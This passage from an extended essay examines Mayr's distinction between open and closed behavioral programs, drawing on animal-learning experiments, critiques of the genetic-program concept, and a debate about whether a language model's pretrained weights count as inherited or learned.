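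Comparing his birds makes this plausible. A phoebe needs whatever inherited machinery produces a phoebe song. A song sparrow needs to pick suitable models from everything it hears, remember them until it begins to sing, and correct its own voice by comparing it with that memory. It also has to do all this at the right age. If it lacks any of these abilities, hearing good songs won't help it.

The same difficulty arose in a computer simulation. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), simulated animals could evolve to spend part of their lives learning and the rest foraging. If a simulation began with a random network, the learning period tended to shrink toward zero, because such a network gains nothing from learning at first. The researchers avoided this by fixing the period at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations and then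 letting its length evolve.

None of this measures the burden, however. Nobody has counted the inherited instructions behind a phoebe's song and a sparrow's and shown that the sparrow needs more. Much of the sparrow's machinery may also serve other purposes. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) describes the bias in Garcia's rats as the result of evolution tuning how readily a general learning mechanism links certain events. On this view, an animal could become much better at one kind of learning through fairly small inherited changes.

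Marler also saw support for his argument in artificial intelligence. As an outsider, he had the impression that engineers kept discovering how many facts and rules they had to supply before a machine could learn. That was a fair impression in 1999, but language models have since learned grammar and many facts from text without being given such rules, though they need far more language than any child hears. Marler also framed his argument as a claim about organisms that learn "quickly and efficiently", and that version is the easiest to defend. A sparrow has only a short period in its youth to learn its song, and an inherited bias saves it from trying most of the alternatives.

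### A switch or new content

Experience can select one of several outcomes for which an animal already has full instructions, or it can supply content that the instructions lack. Mayr's definition of an open program does not clearly separate these two effects.

Ants show selection clearly. Marler notes that a female ant inherits instructions for becoming either a worker or a queen, which differ in body and behavior. Which she becomes depends on factors such as food, temperature, the size of the egg, and whether the colony already has a queen. A North American moth has a similar switch. Its caterpillars grow to resemble either oak catkins or oak twigs, depending on the tannins in their diet. If an experimenter moves a caterpillar to the wrong part of the tree, it crawls back to the part it resembles.

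This report calls such cases cue-selected openness. The effect of experience can be large and permanent, but a cue that picks one of two outcomes supplies at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The salmon, by contrast, has content-supplying openness. The experimenters could choose a chemical the species had never encountered, and the fish still used it to find a stream.

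Kawecki makes a related distinction in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of his laboratory's work on fruit flies. He argues that learning differs from other responses to the environment because it can produce a useful response to a situation the species has never met. Many birds prepare to migrate when the days shorten, a response that evolved through natural selection. A bird can also learn to peck at a geometric shape for food, although no such shape ever fed its ancestors. Marler was less inclined to separate learning from other responses to the environment. He treated it as one more case in which a genotype can produce different outcomes in different surroundings.

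On a strict reading of Mayr's definitions, an ant's caste program looks closed, because the genotype contains the complete instructions for both castes. But information from early life has a lasting effect on which instructions the ant follows, and that sounds like an open program. It seems better to state which kind of openness a program has than to label it simply open or closed.

Birds may learn song both by selecting among patterns they already have and by taking in new content. A swamp sparrow's preference for certain syllables could mean that it already has rough versions of them and that hearing a song merely selects among these. Selection makes it much harder to explain the white-crowned sparrows that copied the song of an unrelated finch. They must have taken in at least some content from their tutors.

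### When learning pays

Learning has obvious advantages, but evolution still leaves some programs closed. Whether it does depends on the drawbacks of learning and on how well an animal's experience predicts what it will face next. A small invented example illustrates this.

Suppose an insect lays its eggs on either orange or pineapple. In any generation, one fruit yields 10 surviving offspring and the other yields 2. Insects with a fixed rule always choose orange, which is the better fruit in a fraction *p* of generations, so they average 2 + 8*p* offspring. A learner samples both fruits first, chooses the one that seemed better, and is right with probability *q*. Sampling takes time that reduces its offspring by one, so its average is 2 + 8*q* − 1. The learner does better only if 8(*q* − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *q* must exceed *p* by more than 0.125.

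| Situation | Orange is the good fruit (*p*) | Sampling gives the right answer (*q*) | Fixed rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good fruit changes, and experience is a good guide | 50% | 90% | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| The good fruit rarely changes | 95% | 90% | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| The good fruit changes, and experience is a poor guide | 50% | 55% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Learning is favored when conditions change between generations but stay steady enough within a lifetime for past experience to be informative. The common claim that a changing environment favors learning leaves out the second condition. In the last row, the good fruit changes as often as in the first row, but the learner loses because its early experience barely predicts which fruit is good when it lays its eggs.

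The averages don't account for compounding, which matters if the same fruit is good for every insect in a given generation. A bad generation then leaves fewer insects to reproduce in the next. Insects following a fixed rule that yields 10 and 2 offspring in alternate generations would increase only as fast as with a steady 4.5 (the square root of 10 × 2), so even the poorly informed learners, at 5.4, would outgrow them. But insects that skipped the sampling and chose at random would average a steady 6, so spreading eggs over both fruits would still be better than sampling to learn which one is good.

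The drawback of learning in the example is the time it takes. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) also stress this drawback in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, since an animal gives up something else it could do while it learns. But in the 2024 simulation, once the networks had evolved enough to make use of learning, better choices made up for the lost foraging time under a broad range of conditions.

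### Breeding flies to learn, or not to

Fruit flies can produce a new generation in about two weeks, so such an example can be run as an experiment. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens did this at the University of Minnesota. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), they observed that "we have few hard facts about how learning evolves". Over 30 generations, they controlled how consistently the same action was best in the flies' environment, which corresponds to *p*, and how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best action, which corresponds to *q*.

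*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap's doctoral thesis (Dunlap-Lehtilä 2009), reports that learning evolved under some combinations of change and reliability and non-learning under others, as the model predicts. In Mayr's terms, the researchers made selection favor a more open or a more closed response in the same species by changing the statistics of its environment.

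Their next experiment, published in 2014, addressed why Garcia's rats were biased toward linking illness with taste. Biologists had supposed that taste had been the reliable clue to illness for the rats' ancestors, but nobody could rerun the history of rats to check. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". She and Stephens instead controlled the conditions under which flies evolved. The flies could learn about bitter quinine from an odor or from a color, and the researchers varied how reliable each clue was, in every combination.

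After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors, odor or color. The experiment shows that selection can produce a learning predisposition fairly quickly from a difference in reliability alone, though it can't show that rats acquired their bias this way.

Kawecki's laboratory bred flies for general learning ability and then studied its drawbacks. Every generation, the researchers offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavored with orange and the other with pineapple. One of them contained quinine, which flies dislike the taste of but can't smell. Three hours later, the flies got fresh orange and pineapple without quinine, and the researchers bred only from eggs laid on the flavor that had been free of quinine before. They switched which flavor had quinine from one generation to the next, so a fixed preference for either flavor gave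 no long-term advantage.

To measure learning, the experimenters taught one group of flies to avoid pineapple and another to avoid orange, then compared the share of eggs that each group laid on orange. A difference of zero means the flies learned nothing, and a difference of one is a perfect score. The flies showed no detectable learning on this test at the start, but within two dozen generations all the selected populations learned well. Ordinary flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had improved an existing ability. The selected flies learned faster and still remembered the lesson after three hours, while ordinary flies had forgotten most of it after one.

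The selected flies were also better at a task that didn't involve fruit, avoiding an odor that the researchers had paired with violent shaking. This result fits the idea of a general learning mechanism that selection can adjust, and fits somewhat less well with the idea of a separate instinct for each kind of learning. Together with the experiment with odors and colors, it suggests that selection can improve learning broadly or narrowly, depending on what it favors.

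Larvae from populations bred for learning survived less well when food was scarce. The researchers raised larvae in competition with a standard strain, with too little food for all to survive. Larvae from ordinary populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their trials, while larvae from the populations bred for learning made up only about 55% in theirs. With plenty of food, the researchers found no difference between the two kinds of population in growth, size or early fertility. However, females bred for learning had lifespans 15% shorter, and males 10% shorter. Conversely, flies bred in another experiment to survive on poor food were worse learners. Wild larvae can't count on plenty of food, which may be why fruit flies had not already evolved to learn better.

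### Can learning help close a program?

Learning may also affect how fixed preferences evolve. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, among others, proposed that learning could help a population survive in a new environment until it evolved inherited traits suited to that environment. Biologists now use the name "Baldwin effect" mainly for cases in which learning speeds up genetic evolution. If learning does have this effect, an open program could help a more closed one evolve.

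Mayr rejected the idea in the 1960s, partly because its supporters assumed that rigid behavior is better than flexible behavior. The fly experiments weaken that objection somewhat, because if the ability to learn makes larvae worse competitors, a rigid response that gives the same result can be better.

Mery and Kawecki looked for the effect directly in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila* (2004). They selected some populations for laying eggs on orange and others for laying on pineapple, and this time the right flavor never changed. In half of the populations in each group, the flies could first taste quinine in the wrong flavor and so learn which to prefer. The researchers then compared how strongly flies from each population preferred the right flavor without any training.

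Learning slowed the evolution of a preference for orange and sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple. The original flies already tended to prefer orange, and Kawecki bases his explanation on this. He supposes that learning helps most when a fly has no strong preference, because a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one.

In a made-up example, two flies would lay 60% and 70% of their eggs on orange without learning. If learning raises these figures to 80% and 84%, the gap between the flies shrinks from 10 points to 4, and selection has less difference to act on. Two other flies would lay 30% and 40% of their eggs on pineapple without learning. The second fly samples pineapple more often and so learns more. If the figures rise to 36% and 56%, the gap grows from 10 points to 20, and selection for an inherited preference becomes stronger. Kawecki presents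 this as a hypothesis, and other explanations remain possible, but the experiment is good evidence that learning can either speed up or slow down the evolution of an inherited preference.

### How Mayr's predictions fared

Mayr predicted in 1974 that long life and parental care would favor open programs. He also predicted that programs would tend to be closed for signals and open for behavior toward food and habitat. Dunlap and Stephens tested something slightly different, the importance of reliable experience. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. It also explains that evidence has been slow to arrive because comparing living species requires assuming a good deal about their past environments, much of which nobody can know.

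The prediction about long life has mixed support. Sally Street and colleagues reported in 2017 that primates that rely more on learning from one another also tend to live longer, as Mayr would have expected, although a correlation can't show which came first. Flies seem to show the opposite, because populations bred to age slowly became poor learners. But that experiment gave the flies no extra reason to learn, so it shows a biological trade-off and doesn't really test Mayr's reasoning. The flies do cast doubt on his suggestion that an animal with only a few weeks to live has little time to use what it learns, since a lesson that is useful three hours later can be worth learning even in a very short life.

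Mayr's idea about parental care seems to be his least tested. Fruit flies do not look after their young, so none of the selection experiments can test it. An experiment would have to vary the protection that young animals receive over many generations, which would be difficult with the birds and mammals that give the most care because they breed so slowly.

Mayr's contrast between signals and other behavior fits the evidence on food and habitat. Rats learn which foods made them ill, salmon learn where they hatched, and flies learn where to lay their eggs. Among signals, the phoebe's song fits the contrast, but the sparrows' songs do not. Such exceptions are common, since songbirds make up nearly half of all bird species and most of them learn their songs.

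Mayr's reason for the prediction is sounder than the prediction itself. A signal does have to stay recognizable, but that doesn't require a closed program. A young swamp sparrow that copies only swamp sparrow syllables will normally develop a recognizable song, even though it learned the song from others. Selection can keep a signal recognizable by restricting what the animal learns, while leaving the details to experience.

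## Does a genome contain a program? Objections and replies, 1970 to 2026

Mayr's open and closed programs both start from instructions in an animal's DNA. If DNA contains no instructions for behavior, no program is closed in Mayr's sense, and it is unclear what experience would add to in an open program.

Peluffo quotes Mayr writing in 1982 that genetic programs control "all manifestations of development and life". Jacob had already made the genetic program central to his 1970 history of heredity. He told a television interviewer in 1979 that the 46 chromosomes of a human embryo contain the instructions for making a child, but that biologists had no idea what language the instructions were in. Several critics have since argued that no such language exists.

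### Why single out the genes?

Developmental systems theory, which grew partly out of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz, treats genes as one kind of cause of development among many, with no special control over the others. It holds that organism and environment together construct each stage of life from the one before, so no genetic program lays out the life cycle in advance. This claim is stronger than the view that genes and environment both matter, which almost everyone accepts and which an overview titled *Developmental Systems Theory* calls a truism.

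The psychologist Susan Oyama supplied much of the theory's philosophy in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). She argued that the effect of any piece of developmental "information" depends on the state the organism has already reached and on the other outcomes still open to it. The same gene can have different effects in different cells or bodies, so on this view it carries no fixed message about behavior.

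In mammals, a region of the Y chromosome called SRY normally starts male development, but in many reptiles the temperature of the egg determines sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this temperature predicts an animal's sex in the same way that a Y chromosome does. Natural selection has also shaped how some parents control the temperature, for example by building nests of rotting vegetation that keep the eggs suitably warm. If SRY carries information about sex, the temperature of the nest seems to carry it too.

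The best answer is the one Mayr gave about the falling stone, that a program is coded, exists before the process it controls, and contains specific instructions. This standard excludes most non-genetic causes. Mallard and wood duck embryos both need oxygen and warmth, so these needs don't explain why the two species respond to different calls. Biologists call such causes permissive, meaning they let development proceed without determining its direction.

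The temperature of a reptile's nest does more than allow the embryo to develop. It is present before the embryo's sex is determined, and different temperatures produce different sexes. Under Mayr's criteria, it fails to qualify as a program only because it is not coded. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that genes code, at most, for the order of amino acids in a protein. A behavior is a distant effect of many proteins, and causing it is different from coding for it. To adapt his comparison, President Nixon's order to cover up the Watergate burglary helped end his presidency, but he did not order that result. Mayr's criteria show that genes are an unusual kind of cause, but not that they contain instructions for behavior.

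Marler's work suggests a better defense. He argued that many environmental causes have their effects only because the organism is prepared for them. An amphibious buttercup grows one kind of leaf in water and another in air because it inherited a response to water as a cue, whereas strong sunlight scorches a leaf by physical impact alone. Marler saw such flexibility as "yet another tribute to the subtlety of genetic contributions". The argument also applies to reptiles, since temperature determines sex only in species that have evolved to respond to it.

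But Marler went too far when he described such responses as "preordained", as one of his own examples shows. A goat born without forelegs learned to walk on its hind legs. After it died, its skeleton was found to have enlarged hind legs, a curved spine and muscles attached in unusual places. Natural selection can hardly have prepared goats for life on two legs. The animal presumably relied on general abilities that all goats inherit, such as learning to balance and growing thicker bone under load, which allowed it to adapt without specifying the result. An open program in Mayr's sense requires only this, and Oyama's view does not rule it out.

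### Is DNA the program or the data?

Someone who believes that development follows a program can still doubt that the program is in the DNA. Payroll software calculates each employee's pay from a list of hours worked. The list strongly affects the result, but the procedure for calculating it is in the software. DNA may be more like the list, and the cell more like the software.

Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of biology, took up this possibility in *Decoding the Genetic Program* (2000). She argued that if development has instructions at all, they lie throughout the fertilized egg, not only in its DNA. She thought biologists had confused the distinction between the genetic and the epigenetic (here, everything in development besides the DNA sequence) with the distinction between a program and its data. By assuming that the two distinctions coincide, they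 had come to think of genes as active and the rest of the cell as passive.

Cloning illustrates her point. To produce Dolly the sheep, Ian Wilmut and his colleagues put the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg without a nucleus of its own. The same DNA that had served an udder cell now served a developing lamb because it was in an egg. A review in Salon (2000) quotes a bolder suggestion from Keller's book *The Century of the Gene*, that the program may be irreducible because "nothing less complex than the organism itself is able to do the job". That goes too far to be useful, because if the program for an organism is the whole organism, it cannot help explain how the organism develops.

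Peluffo offers a partial reply on behalf of Jacob and Monod. The program they described was separate from the blueprints for proteins, so it was not what Keller calls data. Some stretches of DNA affect when and where a cell makes particular proteins, which sounds more like a procedure than a list. The line between program and data also moves in computing, where a program is data to the software that copies it. DNA might likewise be data for the enzymes that copy it but work more like a program during development.

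Still, Keller needs only the claim that some of the instructions are outside the DNA, and that seems right. Mayr could have accepted it more easily than his definition suggests. Among the forerunners of the genetic program, he quoted the cell biologist E. B. Wilson, who in 1925 traced the orderly division of an egg to an "underlying organization of the egg". Wilson, writing long before anyone knew what DNA did, meant some material arrangement in the egg's substance. Such an arrangement exists before the egg divides, which is what Mayr needed to explain goals without causes in the future. His reasoning still holds if the inherited instructions belong to the whole egg, but his definition of a closed program would have to change because it mentions only DNA.

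### Ducklings that hear themselves

Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator have never heard a mother duck. When they hear the maternal calls of a mallard and a wood duck at the same time, they approach the mallard call, while wood ducklings approach the wood duck call. The mallards respond to a rate of about four notes a second, and the wood ducklings to a drop in pitch at around 1,200 hertz. Most people would conclude from a deprivation experiment that these preferences are innate. Mayr would probably have expected the programs to be closed, because the behavior is a response to a signal.

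The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb pointed out that an isolated duckling can still hear itself. Ducklings start calling before they hatch, and their calls share key features with their own species' maternal call. In *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, Gottlieb (1991) reports that ducklings that could not hear their own or their siblings' calls lost their usual strong selectivity for that call. A later review, *Developmental and dynamic systems*, makes the slightly stronger claim that muting the ducklings eliminated the preference.

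Hearing the ducklings' call at four notes a second worked for mallard embryos, but those that heard it at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second responded no better than embryos that heard nothing. The experience worked equally well before or after hatching, as long as the ducklings had about 48 hours before the test.

Gottlieb then found that a duckling's voice also protects it from learning the wrong call. Muted mallards that heard a chicken's maternal call could become attached to it, and chose it even when the mallard maternal call was playing at the same time. Ducklings that had heard the normal mallard contact call resisted this. Gottlieb admitted that he had not expected that the mallard maternal call could be overridden. Many biologists had credited canalization, the tendency of development to reach its usual outcome despite disturbances, to genes alone, but in these ducklings it also depends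 on ordinary experience.

A defender of Mayr can reply that the duckling learns nothing about mallards from the outside world, because it inherits the means to make the right sound and then hears itself make it. The information is indeed inherited. But Mayr's closed programs were also supposed to need nothing from experience, and the duckling's behavior doesn't develop properly if it can't hear itself.

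### The trouble with "innate"

The ducklings are one example of a wider problem with the word "innate". The philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson collected 26 proposed definitions and rejected most of them as unclear, or as true of every trait or of none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they kept eight as reasonable candidates. For example, an innate trait might be one that appears reliably at a certain stage of life, one that is typical of the species, one that is an evolutionary adaptation, or one that is insensitive to certain changes in the environment during development.

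The mallards' preference appears reliably, is typical of mallards, and is presumably an adaptation. It is insensitive to only some changes in the environment, since removing the mother makes no difference but silencing the duckling does. Mameli and Bateson concluded that nobody should infer one of these properties from another without evidence of a cause that links them.

People make the inference anyway. Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, thinks the everyday idea of innateness rests on a belief that each species has an inner nature. He and his colleagues described birdsongs to people without scientific training and asked whether each song was innate. People were more likely to say yes if the song was fixed or typical of the species and, to a lesser degree, if it was useful. In a 2013 study by Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels, scientists answered much as other people did, though the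 sample of scientists was fairly small.

Some philosophers defend the word "innate". Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that the properties do go together in psychology, even if they don't in biology. Fiona Cowie thinks the vagueness has done science no harm. Northcott and Piccinini try to repair the concept in *Conceived This Way*, which defines a trait as innate to the degree that its causes were already within the organism when the organism began. This definition covers causes in the egg as well as in the DNA.

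Mayr's definitions refer to "complete instructions" and do not use "innate", which makes them at least more definite. But biologists have mostly identified closed programs by the same signs that people take for innateness, such as a behavior that looks the same throughout a species and appears in isolated animals. Incubator-hatched mallards show both signs, yet their behavior depends on an experience that nobody had thought to remove.

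### Noble and the case against any program

In *The principles of systems biology*, the Oxford physiologist Denis Noble and Reine Bourret (2026) deny that there is a program in the genome, in the brain, or at any other level of an organism. They describe the genome as a database. The paper revises a set of principles that Noble published in 2008.

One objection starts from the fact that DNA cannot copy itself accurately. Outside a cell, chemical copying makes about one error in every few thousand base pairs, the units of the DNA sequence. At that rate, each copy of a genome of three billion pairs would contain nearly a million errors. Living cells correct the copy until only about one error in ten billion pairs remains, which is less than one per genome. This is strong evidence that DNA depends on the cell, but it doesn't settle whether DNA contains instructions, since a cookbook contains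 instructions and can't print itself.

Critics of the genetic program have a better argument in the heartbeat. The voltage across a heart cell's membrane opens and closes channels that charged particles flow through, and the flow changes the voltage. In a computer model of this loop, holding the voltage steady also stops the channels' rhythmic opening and closing. The rhythm arises from the interaction between the channels and the whole cell, so the cell doesn't need a stored schedule of beats. Biologists should therefore be slow to infer a program from regular, useful activity. Mayr had warned against inferring one from predictability, but he never explained how to tell a stored instruction from a loop like this.

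Noble and Bourret also report an experiment in which researchers put a carp nucleus into a goldfish egg that had no nucleus. The resulting fish had about halfway between the numbers of vertebrae typical of the two species. This result supports Keller's view that an animal inherits more than its DNA, but it is equally consistent with the whole egg containing a program and with there being no program.

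Noble and Bourret's most general argument is that any "program" in an organism is just the organism's functioning, so the word adds nothing. This may be true of the heartbeat, but it is much less convincing for learned behavior. A young sparrow memorizes a song long before it sings, and a salmon remembers the smell of its stream for a year and a half before using it. Both animals store something that exists apart from the later behavior and guides it. Noble and Bourret's case against programs in the brain hardly addresses such memories. It mostly concerns the claustrum, a brain region that Francis Crick had linked to consciousness, and an animal can store a song whether or not consciousness has a particular location.

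A database holds information that something else uses. By describing the genome as a database, Noble and Bourret disagree with Mayr about whether genes give instructions, but they still accept that organisms inherit information in their DNA.

### The distinction without the word "program"

The objections seriously weaken the idea that DNA contains complete instructions, but they do much less to weaken the contrast Mayr used that idea to explain. Whether or not biologists use the word "program", what a gosling meets after hatching changes whom it follows, while a cowbird that grew up with sparrows still seeks out other cowbirds.

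One way to keep the contrast is to rate each behavior as more or less open, much as Northcott and Piccinini do for innateness. But a single score for how far a behavior depends on experience would vary with the animals and conditions being compared. An example based on the work of the philosopher Elliott Sober shows why. Suppose one variety of corn grows five inches taller than a second under either of two fertilizers. The difference in height then seems to come from the genes. Now suppose a third variety grows as tall as the first under one fertilizer but five inches taller under another. In this comparison the environment seems to matter more, although the first variety hasn't changed.

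A single score would also hide a difference within the gosling's following behavior, which is very open about which individual to follow but much less open about when the gosling learns this. It is better to apply "open" and "closed" to one behavior and one kind of information at a time.

A behavior is closed or open with respect to a kind of information it depends on, over a range of conditions. It is closed if animals with the same inheritance come to act on the same information whatever they experience within that range. It is open if the animals inherit a way of taking the information from experience, so that different experiences lead them to act on different information later. "Inheritance" here means everything an animal starts life with, including the genome and the rest of the egg.

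| Behavior | Information | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gosling follows its parent | Which individual to follow | The first thing to answer its call varies | Open |
| A cowbird joins a flock | Which species to join | It grows up with other species | Closed |
| A salmon returns to breed | The smell of its stream | The smell varies while it is young | Open |
| A mallard duckling approaches a call | Which species' call to approach | It can hear itself | Closed |
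| A mallard duckling approaches a call | Which species' call to approach | It is mute and hears a chicken | Open |

The two mallard rows differ only in the conditions, so anyone who calls a behavior closed has to state the range of conditions they mean. Sober suspected that only the purpose of an inquiry can settle which range is appropriate. Ducklings that can hear themselves are the sensible choice for a biologist studying wild mallards, while the mute ducklings matter more to one studying how the preference develops.

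Programs in the same row can still differ in how open they are. The salmon's program, where experience supplies the content, is more open than the program for an ant's caste, where a cue selects the outcome, because experience can set the salmon's behavior in more ways. The phrase "inherit a way of taking the information" excludes changes caused by a blow to the head, as Mayr's own wording did.

Mayr introduced programs to explain how behavior can have a goal, and this version doesn't explain that or describe the mechanism inside the animal. But an experimenter can test it by varying one kind of experience and checking what the animal does later, without having to find instructions in the DNA. It requires a starting point that separates what the animal begins with from what it learns. The fertilized egg is the natural choice for an animal, but the choice is much less obvious for a language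 model.

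## Which part of a trained model counts as inherited? The debate since 2018

To make a language model, engineers choose a network design and a learning rule, give the network random weights, pretrain it, fine-tune it and release it. More than one of these stages could be treated as the equivalent of the fertilized egg, and the model's behavior can't be classified as open or closed until someone picks one.

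There are two plausible baselines. Under the first, which we can call the untrained baseline, a model inherits only its architecture (the plan of how its parts connect) and its learning rule. Pretraining then counts as experience, so every trained model is the product of an open program. Under the second, the release baseline, a model inherits the weights it has at release, and only later events count as experience. For example, a chatbot's ability to name the capital of France is learned under the untrained baseline but inherited under the release baseline.

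### What AlphaZero started with

In debates about whether AI needs built-in knowledge, people usually count whatever a system has before training as inherited. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) applied this standard to superhuman board-game programs from the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind had described one of them, AlphaGo Zero, as starting from a blank slate because it learned Go without studying human games.

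Marcus replied that the programmers had supplied a great deal. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, the layout of the board and a method of searching through moves and countermoves. Its network was designed in a way that helped it recognize a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. The program also had a procedure that exploited the symmetry of Go, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. Chess lacks this symmetry, so DeepMind left the procedure out when the successor program, AlphaZero, learned chess. People were therefore still deciding what each system needed to start with.

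Marcus put the general point as an equation, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. For a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny. But no way of generalizing from examples is best for every problem, so any learner has to start with one, and Marcus cited mathematical results to argue that neither *a* nor *r* can be zero. Lorenz had reached much the same conclusion about animals with his "innate schoolmarm".

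Marcus was less accurate about how much a machine would need built in. He thought understanding language would probably require built-in operations on the tree structure of sentences, but language models learned grammar without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, the debate over these models starts from the idea that they have no language-specific knowledge or biases before training. If only what a model has before training counts as inherited, nearly everything it can tell a user is learned.

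Marcus also attacked the suggestion that evolution is just a slow form of learning. He thought this made "learning" so broad that it covered everything either side believed, and that one might as well say rock formations are the product of learning. Using the release baseline broadens "inheritance" instead, because it means counting the results of training as inherited. That needs a better justification than a loose resemblance between training and evolution.

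### Zador's "supervised evolution"

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argued that "lifetime" and "experience" are not well defined for an artificial network. Animals evolve across generations and learn within a single life, but a network's training has to fill both roles. Zador therefore suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples that come with the right answers.

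But he also calculated how little an animal can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about one gigabyte. The brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>), so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, nearly half a million times what the genome can hold.

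The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck, and he suspected that it helps animals by favoring rules general enough to work in many situations. Young rats, for example, start forming a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. They inherit the tendency to make maps but learn each map's content from the place itself, which is very much what Mayr meant by an open program. Engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task, by contrast, usually pass on all or most of its connections.

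This counts against treating released weights as a genotype, but less than it first seems to. Zador's own example, the worm *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and by the same method a full list of those connections would take only about 7 kilobytes. A worm can inherit its wiring in detail, so the bottleneck applies to large brains and is not a condition for being inherited. Mayr's definitions include no size limit either, and a closed program, with its "complete instructions", would require a rather detailed inheritance.

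### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

By 2025, people who build language models were having a similar argument. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A zebra can run within minutes of its birth because evolution has built so much into it. Karpathy sees pretraining as a practical way to give a machine a comparable start, although he is generally wary of comparisons with animals.

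Patel objected that evolution provides a way to find knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. He also thought a model's weights correspond to a brain, which doesn't exist yet in the sperm and egg. His figures for one version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, imply that its weights hold about 130 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the capacity of a human genome.

Karpathy conceded much of this, but answered that a network gains two separate things from pretraining, knowledge and the internal machinery for tasks such as learning from its context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery, because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember.

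A year later, an experiment in *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) came close to separating the two. The researchers trained a model on no real text. Each training sequence was generated from a new set of random rules, so the model could predict it only by inferring those rules from the earlier part of the sequence. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first its prediction loss was eight bits per byte, no better than guessing among the 256 possible values of each byte. By the end of a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

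Those weights contain a way of learning languages but no language, which is what Patel said evolution provides. So pretraining can produce something quite like a genotype in this respect. However, the experiment measured prediction, and such a model is very different from a shop assistant. The weights of a commercial model contain both the learning machinery and an enormous amount of knowledge.

In a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Models start from random weights and need trillions of words, far more than any person encounters, whereas people start with a brain that evolution has already organized. He placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, and didn't expect any stage of a model's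 training to match a human one exactly.

Others reject evolution as an analogy for AI training. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what one generation of animals learns is lost when they die, while pretraining has no such break because every adjustment starts from the weights that the previous ones left. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, likewise describe ordinary training as a single long procedure "without inherited constraints". They added the missing stage by giving a model a wiring plan from an outer, evolution-like process before it learned from 100 million pieces of text. The model did as well as or better than two closely matched models.

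Another experiment suggests that inspecting a network's weights may not reveal what it inherited. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolution and learning changed the same weights in separate steps. The evolved networks performed no better at first but learned about ten times faster, so what they had inherited became visible only once they began to learn. Because both processes changed the same weights, the researcher has to choose a point in time to separate inherited from acquired information.

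### Choosing a baseline for a deployed model

The choice of baseline depends on what someone wants to find out, not on whether pretraining resembles evolution. The untrained baseline suits a linguist who wants to know whether grammar can be learned from text. It is much less useful for comparing deployed systems. Under that baseline, a spam filter that never changes and a chatbot that can use a fact from a minute ago are both products of open programs, because both were trained. The release baseline can distinguish them.

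It also fits Mayr's 1992 reasoning, in which a program's origin does not matter. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They write that deployed models do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, because their weights are frozen, but that adapting to a context can still be seen as a form of learning.

The published work closest to the release baseline is probably *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025). It compares the fixed weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to a genotype, and the model's context to a cue from the environment. Its biological example is the water flea, whose armor depends on such a cue.

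They also tested predictions drawn from the comparison by training small networks to label characters from 1,623 classes, each of which had a hidden label of 0 or 1. The context always included a labeled example from the right class, so a network could either copy that label or use one stored in its weights. When the hidden labels stayed the same throughout training, the networks mostly came to rely on their weights. When the labels kept changing and the examples were reliable, they relied on the context. Dunlap and Stephens had found much the same pattern in their flies.

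One result differed from the biology. When the examples were perfectly reliable, the networks kept copying from the context even if the hidden labels never changed. The researchers suggest that a network may need almost no extra resources to stay flexible, or that memorizing all those labels is too hard. They claim only that the two systems adapt in similar ways, not that weights work like genes.

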